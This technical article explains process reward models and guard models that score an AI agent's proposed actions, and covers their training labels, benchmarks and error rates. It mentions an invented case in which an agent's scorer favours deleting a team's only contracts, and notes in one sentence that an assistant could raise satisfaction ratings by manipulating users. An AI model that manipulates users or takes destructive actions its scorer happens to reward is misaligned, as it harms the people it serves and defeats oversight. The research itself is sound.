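# Process reward models that judge an agent's actions before they are taken, and how their errors limit safe search

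## Judging an agent's action before it is taken

An AI agent is a system that works on a task by taking actions, such as typing commands, clicking buttons or calling software tools, and reading the results. A language model inside the agent, called the policy, proposes what to do next. Many agents now have another model that rates proposed actions before the agent carries any of them out. A model trained on examples to score the individual steps of an attempt is called a process reward model, or PRM. Some developers instead prompt a general-purpose model to do the rating. Both are scorers, which are models that rate or compare candidate actions.

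Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a team's shared drive. The agent has listed the top level of the drive and found that one folder, named "archive", takes up most of it. The policy now proposes three actions, and the scorer gives each a number between 0 and 1. (The case and the numbers are invented.)

| Candidate action | What it would do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| List the contents of "archive" with their sizes | Show which files take up the space | 0.81 |
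| List the top level of the drive again | Return what the agent already has | 0.22 |
| Delete "archive" | Free most of the space and destroy the only copies of the team's signed contracts | 0.64 |

The agent runs the listing and drops the other two candidates. The result is added to the record of the attempt, and the next turn starts with new ones.

In symbols, let $h$ be the history: the user's request and every action and result so far. The policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to possible next actions, and the agent draws $N$ candidates $a_1, \dots, a_N$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid h)$. The scorer computes $f(h, a_i)$ for each of them, and the agent carries out the candidate with the highest $f$:

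$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, \dots, a_N\}} f(h, a)$$

*WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) uses per-turn selection with a PRM for web browsing. At each turn, it samples five candidate actions from the policy and executes the one with the highest PRM score.

The rule can only choose among the actions the policy proposes, and only the order of their scores matters. If the policy had proposed only the repeated listing and the deletion, the agent would have deleted the folder, because the deletion scored 0.64 and the listing 0.22. The rule does not make an agent stop when every candidate is bad, so stopping requires a minimum score or a separate check.

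### Where step scoring came from

An outcome reward model, the older kind of scorer, predicts whether a finished attempt succeeded. It gives the whole trajectory (the full sequence of actions and results) a single score, so when an attempt fails, the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

Researchers developed process reward models on school mathematics, using language models that write their solutions line by line. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) described each line as an action and the model writing it as a policy. They trained an outcome model to predict whether the final answer would be right, and a process model to predict whether the steps so far were right. The process model was trained on solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. The two models did about equally well at choosing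 among 96 sampled solutions per problem, with the final answer wrong 14.8% of the time for the outcome model and 14.1% for the process model.

A policy trained only on whether its final answers were right made at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 11.4% for a policy trained to imitate human-written solutions. Both figures are rough because the annotators disagreed a good deal. One solution with a wrong step assumes there are "2 days in a day" when counting face masks, but still gets the right total.

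Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and far more human feedback, about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Its PRM chose from up to 1,860 sampled solutions per problem and got 78.2% of 500 held-out problems right. It beat the outcome model at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. The two models were trained on different data, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment that kept the solutions the same and varied only the kind of feedback.

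Human labels on that scale are expensive, and Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, 2024) did not use them. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic technique. The policy continues from a given step several times, and the step counts as good if any of these continuations, or rollouts, reaches the goal. Step scoring has since spread to code, robotics and agents, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In the survey's general formula, a PRM takes the problem and the steps so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. We can write this number as $f(h, a)$, where $a$ is the latest step and $h$ is everything before it.

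The mathematical results don't carry over directly to agents, because "process" refers to what is scored, and a PRM can score steps after they have all been taken. Lightman and colleagues had the policy write complete solutions, then used the PRM to score every line and chose the solution with the highest product of line scores. Uesato and colleagues also tried choosing line by line when producing answers, which raised the final-answer error by one to two percentage points compared with choosing among finished solutions. In mathematics, then, waiting until the end gave slightly better results, and its only drawback was the computing time.

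### Why agents cannot always wait

Kim and colleagues contrast a bad proof, which can be discarded, with a web agent that makes eight attempts at booking a nonrefundable flight. If a scorer picks the best attempt only after all eight are booked, the user is left with seven extra tickets. They conclude that the decision has to be made for each action. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast with mathematics and mentions mistaken emails and deleted files. In *Look Before You Leap*, Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a critic that examines each operation on a phone or web page before the agent performs it, partly because of the risk of unwanted deletions and payments.

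Kim and colleagues go further and write that outcome models cannot serve web agents at all while the agents are working. This is too strong, because where developers can reset the environment, an agent can discard failed attempts as freely as a mathematics model can. Xi and colleagues sample whole trajectories and keep the one with the highest score on a web-shopping benchmark and two game-like ones. No real orders are shipped in the shopping benchmark, and failed attempts have no lasting effects. The flight argument applies only to some actions on live systems.

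*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents whose work users can inspect and roll back, sorts actions into three kinds. A reversible action leaves no trace once undone, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form. A compensatable action has lasting effects that a further action can offset, such as sending a wrong notification that a second message can cancel. An irreversible action makes a permanent change, and the paper's examples are deleting an account's archives and completing a financial settlement.

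Whether an action is reversible depends on the situation as well as the command. Deleting "archive" would be reversible if the team had a backup. Much of what a browsing agent does is easy to reverse, since one press of the back button often undoes a poor click, as Xi and colleagues point out. So an agent can get by with a mediocre scorer on most turns, but it needs a good one on the few turns where the next action can't be undone, and it has to recognise those turns.

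### Before the action, after its result, after the attempt

*Coati* (2026), a system for running agents on phones, includes an example of a check that caught a mistake before an order was submitted. The task was to fill in an order form for three copies of an item. The agent left the counter at two, completed the rest of the form and chose "Submit order". Before the tap, the system used a fast model to check whether the screen satisfied the task, and the model detected that the number of copies was 2 instead of 3. The agent then tapped the plus button once, confirmed the number and submitted the order. Without that check, only the audit at the end of the task could have found the mistake, after the order had gone out. The developers chose this single run as an example, so it does not show how often the check works.

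One advantage of judging an action after it is taken is that the result is visible. In *VisCritic*, Qian (2026) trains a model to compare the screenshots from before and after a click. In the motivating example, an agent aims for "Order" but hits "Share" beside it, and an unexpected pop-up reveals the error. A scorer that read only the agent's stated intention to press "Order" would have missed it. Qian's model can also rank candidate actions before the click, but it then needs a screenshot predicted by a world model, which is a model that predicts what an action would do without carrying it out. Any mistake in the predicted screenshot affects the score, so Qian recommends checking the real result by default. This is sensible when the mistake opens a pop-up that the agent can close, but checking after a payment is too late to prevent it.

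Some mistakes don't show in the next screen either. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators go through 300 failed attempts by computer-using agents and mark the earliest step at which the original mistake became recognisable. Often that was several steps after the mistake. They then measured how the delay affects recovery by having agents take over tasks in which a mistake had already been made. Qwen3-VL-Plus, an Alibaba model from 2025, finished 55.1% of the tasks when it took over directly after the mistake, but 33.5% when it took over five steps later. Completion rates for the other agents they tested fell in much the same way.

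The same team uses three models in one pipeline for producing training data. A progress critic rates proposed actions before the agent takes them, an action critic checks whether each step was executed properly, and an outcome model judges the finished attempt. Human annotators agreed with them 88.7%, 90.6% and 90% of the time, respectively. These similar rates don't show that judging actions beforehand is nearly as reliable as judging them afterwards, because the three models assess different things and a plan can be easy to approve for reasons unrelated to its outcome.

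Accuracy figures for scorers need the same care. In the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, for instance, the model under test receives the complete trajectory before labeling each step, so it can use what happened at step nine to judge step four. An agent deciding whether to take step four doesn't have that information.

### Progress, correctness and harm

The number $f(h, a)$ can also measure correctness, progress or harm. A step is correct if it is right in itself, such as a valid piece of algebra or a click that lands on the intended button. It makes progress if it brings the goal closer. It is harmful if it damages anything the user or other people care about, whether or not the task mentions it.

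Even in mathematics, a step can be correct without making progress. Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive only if it also moved the solution forward. Early in the labelling, some solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that were correct but made hardly any progress.

Xi and colleagues score an agent's action by its promise, written $Q^\pi(h, a)$, which is the expected final reward if the policy carries on from that action. Progress is the change in promise from one step to the next. They argue that correctness is mostly the wrong criterion for agents. An agent that wants to post a comment may first have to log in, and going to the login page is the right move even though it takes the agent further from the comment box. Kim and colleagues use a model that writes a checklist of subgoals for the task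 and estimates, for each item, the probability that it is done and the probability that it is under way. An item's score is the first probability plus half the second, and the reward is the average over the list. With four items, one certainly done, one certainly under way and two untouched, the reward is $(1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375$. Qian uses separate outputs for whether the action succeeded and how far the task has advanced.

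None of these formulas includes harm. Deleting "archive" is by far the worst of the three candidates, yet it is correct in the narrow sense that the command is valid and does what it is meant to do. It also makes a lot of progress, because it frees the space the user asked for. Asking the user which folders matter would be safe but would free no space.

Even a label for "harmful" steps may not cover such side effects. Fan and colleagues give a step −1 if it is "incorrect or harmful", but they define the label by the step's effect on the task. It covers fabricated evidence, a broken policy rule, and a failed action repeated without any change of approach. Contracts lost along the way would count only if losing them broke a rule or got in the way of the task. They also point to another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, in which experts review web agents for side effects as well as for success.

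Uesato and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2022. They noted that a wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers also tends to reward sound steps. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve an agent's results. For example, an assistant may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. Evidence that a scorer raises an agent's success rate therefore doesn't show whether it also keeps the agent from doing damage. A developer who wants to prevent damage can add a guard model, a scorer that decides whether a proposed action is safe enough to carry out.

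Guard models, like all scorers, make mistakes. A false approval occurs when a scorer accepts a bad or harmful action or ranks it first, and a false alarm occurs when it rejects an acceptable one. Lightman and colleagues wrote that a system built on a reward model is "only as reliable as the reward model itself". On the shared drive, the scores for the listing and the deletion differed by 0.17, and a slightly larger error would have led the agent to delete the team's contracts. An agent can draw more candidates at each turn, or use tree search, which explores several branching sequences of actions before committing to one. Both methods give the policy more chances to propose something good, but also give the scorer more chances to overrate something bad. How far can people trust an agent that searches over actions with an imperfect scorer to finish the task, and to do no harm on the way?

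## How a model learns to score actions

Developers train a scorer on examples that pair a history $h$ and an action $a$ with a target number, adjusting the model until $f(h, a)$ comes close to the targets. Records of agent attempts rarely contain these numbers, but developers can get them by letting the policy continue from each step, by treating an expert's actions as correct, or by asking a stronger model or a person for a judgement. Each method introduces its own kind of error, which the scorer also learns.

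### Estimating success with rollouts

Rollouts estimate an action's promise, $Q^\pi(h, a)$, which is the chance of success if an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A developer puts the environment in the state just after the action, runs the policy from there to the end $K$ times, and divides the number of successes, $k$, by $K$.

Suppose a developer does this on a disposable copy of the shared drive, with $K = 8$ and a test program that counts an attempt as successful if it frees 100 gigabytes. (The numbers are again invented.) After the agent lists the contents of "archive", six of the eight rollouts succeed. The estimate and its standard error are

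$$\hat{Q} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8}} \approx 0.15$$

If six of eight rollouts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the action's chance of success runs from about 0.41 to 0.93. Eight rollouts can separate a hopeless action from a promising one, but they are too few to reliably rank two decent ones. If the true chances of success are 0.7 and 0.5, the worse action gets more successes 14% of the time and ties another 14%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

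More rollouts don't correct the label for the third candidate, deleting "archive". All eight rollouts succeed because the deletion has already freed the space, so it gets a label of 1.0. A scorer that fits these labels well will rate the deletion above the listing. The test program measures free space but doesn't check for lost contracts, and a success label can only reflect the side effects that the success test checks.

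Many developers also reduce the fraction to a yes or no, counting any success as a yes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team did this with eight completions from each step. Under that rule, an action with a 10% chance of success gets a positive label with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$, and an action with a 70% chance almost always gets one, so the labels lose most of the difference between them. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows mathematically that positive labels are least reliable when few of the rollouts succeeded.

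Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and their scorers got worse as the threshold rose. This is likely because a policy often fails on hard problems wherever it starts from, so a strict threshold marks many sound steps as wrong.

A rollout in mathematics only generates more text, but an agent's rollout takes real actions, and the developer has to restore the environment before each one. Xi and colleagues used 16 rollouts per step in one comparison, and at that rate a 20-step attempt needs 320. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) rejects per-step rollouts as unreliable, and as infeasible for long and complex tasks. Developers can rarely restore a live website to an earlier state, so rollout labels mostly have to come from sandboxes and simulators.

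### Two methods called AgentPRM

Two research groups published methods named AgentPRM in 2025. The earlier one, by Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoids restarting the environment halfway through a task. The policy attempts the same tasks many times from the beginning, and a program groups the attempts that pass through the same history and action. The target $\hat{Q}(h, a)$ is the average final reward in that group, with later rewards discounted. The scorer then minimises

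$$-\left[\hat{Q} \log f(h, a) + (1 - \hat{Q}) \log(1 - f(h, a))\right]$$

which is lowest when $f(h, a) = \hat{Q}$, so fractional targets survive training.

Next, the policy trains to propose actions that the scorer rates highly, the new policy produces new attempts, and the cycle repeats. A penalty keeps each policy close to the one before it, because the scorer has only learned from the previous policy's attempts. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 64.9% to 88.1% in three rounds. It reached 91.0% when a scorer also chose among 16 candidate actions at each turn.

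This method is weakest when groups are small, because an action that occurs in only one attempt gets its label from that attempt alone. Small groups are less of a problem in a text game, where histories often repeat, than on the open web. In Choudhury's experiment with 10,000 training attempts, the policy's process reward kept rising during training while its success rate fell from 82% to 70%. Training several scorers on separate parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose.

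The AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues trains on promise and progress together. Its first loss is the squared error in promise:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(f(h_t, a_t) - \hat{Q}_t\right)^2\right]$$

The second is the squared error in the change from one step to the next:

$$L_A = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\left(f(h_t, a_t) - f(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\right) - \left(\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1}\right)\right)^2\right]$$

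The total loss is $L_Q + \beta L_A$, with $\beta = 1$ in the experiments. Suppose the targets for two successive steps are 0.4 and 0.7. One scorer outputs 0.5 and 0.8, and another outputs 0.5 and 0.6. Both are off by 0.1 at each step, so they have the same $L_Q$. But the first scorer's outputs rise by 0.3, as the targets do, so its $L_A$ is 0. The second's rise by only 0.1, so its $L_A$ is 0.04.

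To get the targets, Xi and colleagues use temporal differences, a technique from reinforcement learning that replaces most rollouts with the scorer's own current estimates. Writing $f_t$ for $f(h_t, a_t)$ and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, which is zero until the end, the target is

$$\hat{Q}_t = f_{t-1} + \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma f_t - f_{t-1}$$

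Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$, set to 0.95, controls how strongly later steps count. The last step's target is the actual outcome. If the score drops sharply at step six, the targets for earlier steps also drop, by smaller amounts the further back they are. The method needs 16 complete attempts per task and no restarts, but any error in the scorer's current estimates carries over into its next set of labels.

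In the paper's comparison, rollout labels took 1.9 times as many tokens as temporal differences on the WebShop shopping benchmark and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid-world game. Temporal differences gave better results in all 18 pairings of task and selection method. However, many of the gaps are only one or two points on test sets of about 100 tasks, and the 18 results are not independent because the pairings share the same scorers. The rollout labels also seem to have used the any-success rule, which may explain part of the difference.

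The progress term also improved performance under every selection method tested. On WebShop, with a search that kept eight partial attempts and tried eight actions from each, the full method reached 76.0% success, compared with 54.5% for a scorer trained on promise alone and 57.0% for an outcome reward model. On BabyAI, the full method scored only slightly higher than the promise-only scorer, 89.8 to 89.1.

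The formula for progress assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Xi and colleagues state this assumption, and it holds in their test environments. Choudhury, however, describes the effects of agents' actions in general as unknown and partly random. If a page fails to load by chance after a good click, promise falls and the progress term penalises the click.

### Labels from a search tree

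Rollouts from neighbouring steps repeat much of the same work, but developers can avoid this repetition by storing attempts as branches of a tree. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) extend the tree where earlier results were good or where the agent has explored little. They value each point in the tree by averaging the outcomes below it, drop points with too few visits, and train a scorer to predict the remaining values by minimising squared error.

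Two other scorers take less computation to produce than the tree-trained one. One is trained only on final outcomes and scores each step by how much more likely the action is under the trained model than under a reference model. The other is an untrained 8-billion-parameter model prompted to pick the best attempt. Across nine agent tasks, choosing the best of five complete attempts gave an average of 61.5 with the tree-trained scorer, 54.7 with the outcome-trained one and 52.1 with the prompted model, compared with 52.7 without any selection. The tree-trained scorer was trained on only three of the nine tasks, so its lead is encouraging, although it lowered the result on one planning task from 37.7 to 33.3.

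Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, build a similar tree but pass up the value of the best branch instead of the average:

$$\hat{Q}(h_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(h_{t+1}, a')$$

where $a'$ ranges over the next actions the agent explored. Take an action with four explored branches, one of which succeeds. With $\gamma = 1$, averaging gives 0.25 and the maximum gives 1. The maximum shows what is possible if the agent continues well, which makes sense if a good scorer will also guide the later steps. It is too optimistic if the agent then stumbles into one of the other three branches, and that matters when the branches involve payments. The tree has another bias, this time towards pessimism. To save computing time, the program stops expanding a branch once it ends with zero reward, so a sound step followed by one bad finish can keep a label of zero.

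Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by using each to select training data, and best-branch values beat averages. When their scorer guided individual actions, the agent scored 82.8 on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. With the same budget, sampling six complete attempts and keeping the one with the best true outcome scored 69.4.

### Why rollout labels did worse in mathematics

Zhang and colleagues trained scorers of the same size on labels from rollouts, a model and people. The model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checked every step of the same 860,000 solutions that the rollouts had labelled. Lightman and colleagues had collected the human labels. The first results column shows how well each scorer finds the first wrong step. It combines the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds that step with the share of sound solutions that it accepts as correct.

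| Source of labels | Solutions | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Correct answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Stronger model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The scorer trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, and the worst at choosing answers. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote over the eight answers beat all three scorers with 66.2%.

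According to Zhang and colleagues, rollouts give weak results because they show whether the policy can still reach the answer from a step, not whether the step itself is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) separates the resulting errors into two kinds. A wrong step gets a good label when the policy later corrects itself, and a right step gets a bad label when the policy later makes a mistake. *SCAN* (2025) likewise traces most misjudged steps to the limits of the model that completes the solutions. If the developer switches to a stronger policy, the labels for the same steps change.

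The fault is hidden when the scorer chooses among finished answers, because only the final answer counts there and policies often reach the right one through flawed steps. The Qwen team kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the model judge agreed on the first error, which left about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on this data found errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the model judgements.

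The objection applies only partly to agents, because Xi and colleagues want to estimate an agent's chance of success anyway. But the estimate depends on which policy makes the rollouts, so an action can get a low label because a weak policy failed after it, even if a strong policy would have succeeded. Recovery can also hide harm. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, notices, and sends it to the right one, the task succeeds and the first email gets a good label.

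The source of the labels also affects how developers should combine scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores of all lines, which makes sense when each score is the probability that one line is correct. A rollout score already covers everything up to the end of the attempt, so multiplying rollout scores counts the same risks repeatedly. In the Qwen team's tests, the last step's score worked better for scorers trained on rollouts, while the product or minimum of the scores worked better for scorers trained on other labels.

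### Expert actions and a checklist

A developer can also record what an expert does and treat different actions as worse, instead of estimating what happens after each action. Kim and colleagues did this for WEB-SHEPHERD. Trained annotators wrote 851 tasks and carried them out on real websites, and reviewers threw out 15% of the annotated data. Several models then proposed alternatives to the annotators' actions, which gave 9,473 preferred actions and 30,960 rejected ones.

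GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turned each task and expert attempt into a checklist of subgoals. It kept the items coarse, such as "filtering" in place of two particular filters, so that the order of clicks would matter less. WEB-SHEPHERD learns to write a checklist itself, to comment on a proposed action, and then to mark each item "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". In symbols, the average over the $L$ items is

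$$f(h, a) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\, P_l(\text{In Progress})\right]$$

where the probabilities are those the model assigns to each mark after writing its comment. The scorer writes five such assessments and averages them. With four items, an action that takes one untouched item to "In Progress" with probability 0.8 adds $0.5 \times 0.8 / 4 = 0.1$ to the score. Two candidates that advance the same item to slightly different degrees are therefore only a few hundredths apart, and a small error in one probability can reverse their order.

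A rejected action may still be correct, because many tasks have more than one good next step. An expert may click a search box before typing, while the policy types into it directly. Kim and colleagues use rules to remove such equivalents, for example when two actions target the same element in a different order, but they acknowledge that the rules can't catch every case. If an expert searches for a camera by name and the policy opens the "Cameras" menu, the rules could easily class the menu click as an error, and the scorer would then learn to penalise a good route.

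The checklist can also be wrong. In a review of successes and failures, one frequent error was an invented subgoal, such as applying a filter on a site that has none. Another was a low score for scrolling that would have brought the needed information into view.

Kim and colleagues also trained a version that outputs only a score and learns from the pairs directly. It minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(f(h, a^+) - f(h, a^-))$, where $a^+$ is the preferred action, $a^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This version did worse, particularly on unfamiliar websites, and made little use of the checklist. Choudhury found hardly any difference between this loss and absolute targets on ALFWorld, but the pairs came from a smaller set because a state had to occur several times to yield a pair.

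Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, uses no success labels. The scorer learns to distinguish steps in expert demonstrations from steps in the policy's own attempts. Every step the policy takes therefore counts as a negative example, even the good ones. The method still works when the expert is clearly better on average. After one round, the policy reached 82.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 73.9% for the AgentPRM version.

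Expert pairs can contain some information about harm that success labels lack. A sensible expert would not delete the team's only contracts, so if a policy proposes it, the deletion becomes a rejected action. But listing the top level of the drive a second time gets the same label, even though it only wastes a turn, so the pair doesn't show how harmful the rejected action is.

### Judgements from a stronger model

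A developer can also have a capable model judge each action, which costs less than human labelling and needs no restarts. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such judgements as one of three sources for a scorer of tool calls. They show a model two possible next calls, have it imagine several further steps after each, and ask whether the task would succeed. They repeat the comparison and discard pairs on which the answers vary too much. This filters out inconsistent judgements but not mistakes the model makes every time.

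The second source is the success rate of each call in logs of past attempts. Agents don't choose calls at random, so a call they mostly make on easy tasks can look better than it is, unless similar situations are grouped very finely. The third is a simulator that assigns random success probabilities to tools and to the transitions between them. Its formulas give every frequently used tool about the same average success probability and assign higher reliability to transitions that occur more often in the logs, so a rare but correct choice tends to look bad.

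Li and colleagues nevertheless found that the simulated pairs helped more than the model's comparisons. Their agents' average task success fell from 49.7% to 38.6% without the simulated pairs, and to 43.9% without the comparisons. GPT-4o decided which attempts counted as successes, so these figures also depend on a model's judgement. In a preliminary analysis, the policy's preferred call had a lower success rate than an available alternative at 49% of the decision points, so a policy's own confidence is evidently not a good substitute for labels.

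Model judges tend to be lenient. Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models against human step labels for tool-using agents and found that the models may lean towards positive labels, and that they had trouble recognising neutral steps. The scorer that the Qwen team trained on model judgements showed a similar pattern. On the hardest set of competition problems, it passed 95.4% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 22.3% of the flawed ones. A scorer with this pattern would approve many of an agent's flawed actions, though it would rarely reject sound ones.

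### Human labels

In the Qwen comparison, the scorer trained on human labels was the best at finding errors. People had labeled only one collection of problems, but the scorer also did best on two harder collections. The main obstacle to human labeling is cost. Agent steps are slower to label than algebra because an annotator has to understand the website or software as well as the task.

Human labels also contain errors. Uesato and colleagues' annotators often disagreed even about school mathematics. An annotator judging an agent's actions may not know what a button does, and may approve a click that looks routine but triggers a payment. Annotators also record only what the instructions ask for. This can be an advantage, because a developer can tell people, or a judging model, to mark damage separately from progress, and guard models need such labels. A rollout provides that information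 only if someone has written a test for the damage.

### A number or a written critique

A model can score actions in two ways, whatever kind of labels it was trained on. The usual design replaces the part of a language model that predicts words with a small component that outputs a number. The other design keeps the language model intact. The model writes out its checks and then a verdict, and the probability of the verdict word can serve as the score.

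Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, compared scorers that write critiques with scorers that give only a number, using reasoning problems. They had a model critique solutions that Lightman and colleagues' labellers had already marked, and kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. A scorer trained on these critiques, which contained about 8,000 step labels, found errors better than a number-only scorer built from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 human labels. It also did better on physics and programming problems, although the critiques were only about mathematics.

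Training was necessary because, without it, the same models sometimes got stuck in loops or solved the problem afresh instead of checking the given solution. Changing a few words in the instructions could also move the untrained models' F1 score by three or four points. The filter checks only the verdicts, so critiques that reach the right verdict by bad reasoning stay in the training data. The trained model may therefore give a convincing but unsound explanation with its score.

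Kim and colleagues found that a scorer for web agents was substantially less accurate when it marked the checklist without first writing a comment. The advantage of critiques therefore probably extends beyond mathematics, but they are slow to generate. The trained critics mostly wrote between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per solution. At that length, an agent comparing five candidates on each of 20 turns would need 100,000 to 500,000 tokens of critique for one task, whereas a scorer that outputs only a number reads each candidate once. A developer could reserve critiques for actions that look irreversible, provided a method that uses less compute can reliably recognise those actions first.

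## How often the scores pick the right action

Researchers can test a scorer without running an agent. They take decisions from past attempts, label the actions an agent took or could have taken, and count how often the scorer matches the labels. Step accuracy is the share of decisions on which it matches. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks on which it matches at every step. First-error accuracy is the share of attempts in which it identifies the same first mistake as the annotators. A scorer can have high step accuracy and much lower trajectory accuracy, because one mismatch makes the whole task count as wrong.

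### One preferred action among five

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench to test scorers for web agents. It contains 776 decisions from 220 tasks. Of these, 707 come from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on websites, and 69 come from WebArena, a simulated web environment for which the team recorded its own demonstrations. At each decision, the scorer receives the user's request, the current page and a checklist of subgoals, and rates five candidate actions. It isn't given the results of any action, so the test resembles the choice an agent faces before it acts.

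The demonstrator's action counts as the preferred one. GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models proposed the other four actions, and the team removed any that would also have worked, first with rules and then by hand. WEB-SHEPHERD's training data was filtered only with rules, so the benchmark's labels should contain fewer errors.

The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of WEB-SHEPHERD. Random guessing would rank the preferred action first at 20% of the steps.

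| Tasks | Preferred action first (single steps) | Preferred action first at every step | At every step, with the scorer's own checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 82.4% | 57.5% | 50.0% |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 80.4% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Mind2Web, new subject areas | 85.9% | 61.2% | 43.8% |
| WebArena | 95.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |

The last column is the most relevant to real use because WEB-SHEPHERD writes its own checklist, as it would have to for a user's new request. In the other two columns, the scorer uses a reference checklist that the team supplied with each task. Without that reference checklist, WEB-SHEPHERD's trajectory accuracy on Mind2Web drops to between 38.5% and 50.0%.

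The WebArena result is uncertain because it probably comes from only 20 tasks. Every trajectory figure for WebArena is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that 85.0% means 17 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. WEB-SHEPHERD may also have had an advantage on WebArena, because the same team recorded the WebArena demonstrations and organised the ones used to train WEB-SHEPHERD. Both sets may reflect habits that the Mind2Web demonstrators didn't have.

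The tasks are short, with about 3.5 decisions on average. If a scorer is right 85.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets 3.5 decisions in a row right with probability $0.859^{3.5} \approx 0.59$, close to the 61.2% in the table. The hard tasks in Kim and colleagues' training data have a median length of about 20 steps, and the probability of getting all 20 right is $0.859^{20} \approx 0.05$. An agent guided by this scorer is therefore likely to take several wrong actions in a long task, but it would not necessarily fail 95% of such tasks, because it can recover from many poor clicks.

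General models did far worse. With the reference checklists, GPT-4o ranked the preferred action first at every step in 15.0% of the WebArena tasks and in 5.1% to 11.6% of the Mind2Web tasks. Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini ranked the preferred action first at only 5.8% of the WebArena steps, well below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possibly because GPT-4o-mini had proposed some of the wrong actions, and a model may give high ratings to actions it would have chosen itself. Ties may also have lowered the result, because the model rated each action on a scale from 1 to 5.

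Giving the scorer a screenshot as well as the page's text didn't reliably help. With the screenshot, the trajectory accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter WEB-SHEPHERD fell on all three Mind2Web groups and rose slightly on WebArena.

All the general models in this comparison date from 2024 or 2025, so the size of WEB-SHEPHERD's lead is out of date. The ordering has held up on WebPRMBench, a later test that also asks for one preferred action among five. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), a trained scorer that was also given a prediction of the page's next state for each candidate action beat both WEB-SHEPHERD and the prompted commercial models in the comparison. It did about as well as WebArbiter, another trained scorer.

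### Two tool calls, one of them wrong

For agents that call software tools, *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the test to a choice between two actions. The scorer receives the history, descriptions of the available tools, and one correct and one incorrect action, not labeled as such. It must pick the correct one, again without seeing any results. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

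The 984 choices come from four existing tool-use benchmarks: GTA, ToolTalk, BFCL and ToolSandbox. The team produced wrong actions in two ways. In the first method, a model proposes the next action at some point in a reference solution, and the team keeps the proposal if it differs from the reference. This isolates single mistakes. In the second, used for BFCL and ToolSandbox, a model attempts the whole task. If it fails, another model compares the attempt with the reference, identifies the first wrong step and writes a corrected action. The scorer then has to choose the correction over the original.

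Both methods can mislabel actions, so three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku) voted on whether each supposedly correct action was strictly better than its rival. The team kept the choices with three yes votes and dropped those with none. People checked some of the choices on which the models disagreed. Human judgements matched 96 of 100 randomly sampled results from this process.

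The team tested 17 scorers, six of which appear below. They trained ToolPRM-GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it picked the correct action. Its training data came from separate BFCL and ToolSandbox tasks.

| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
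| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% |
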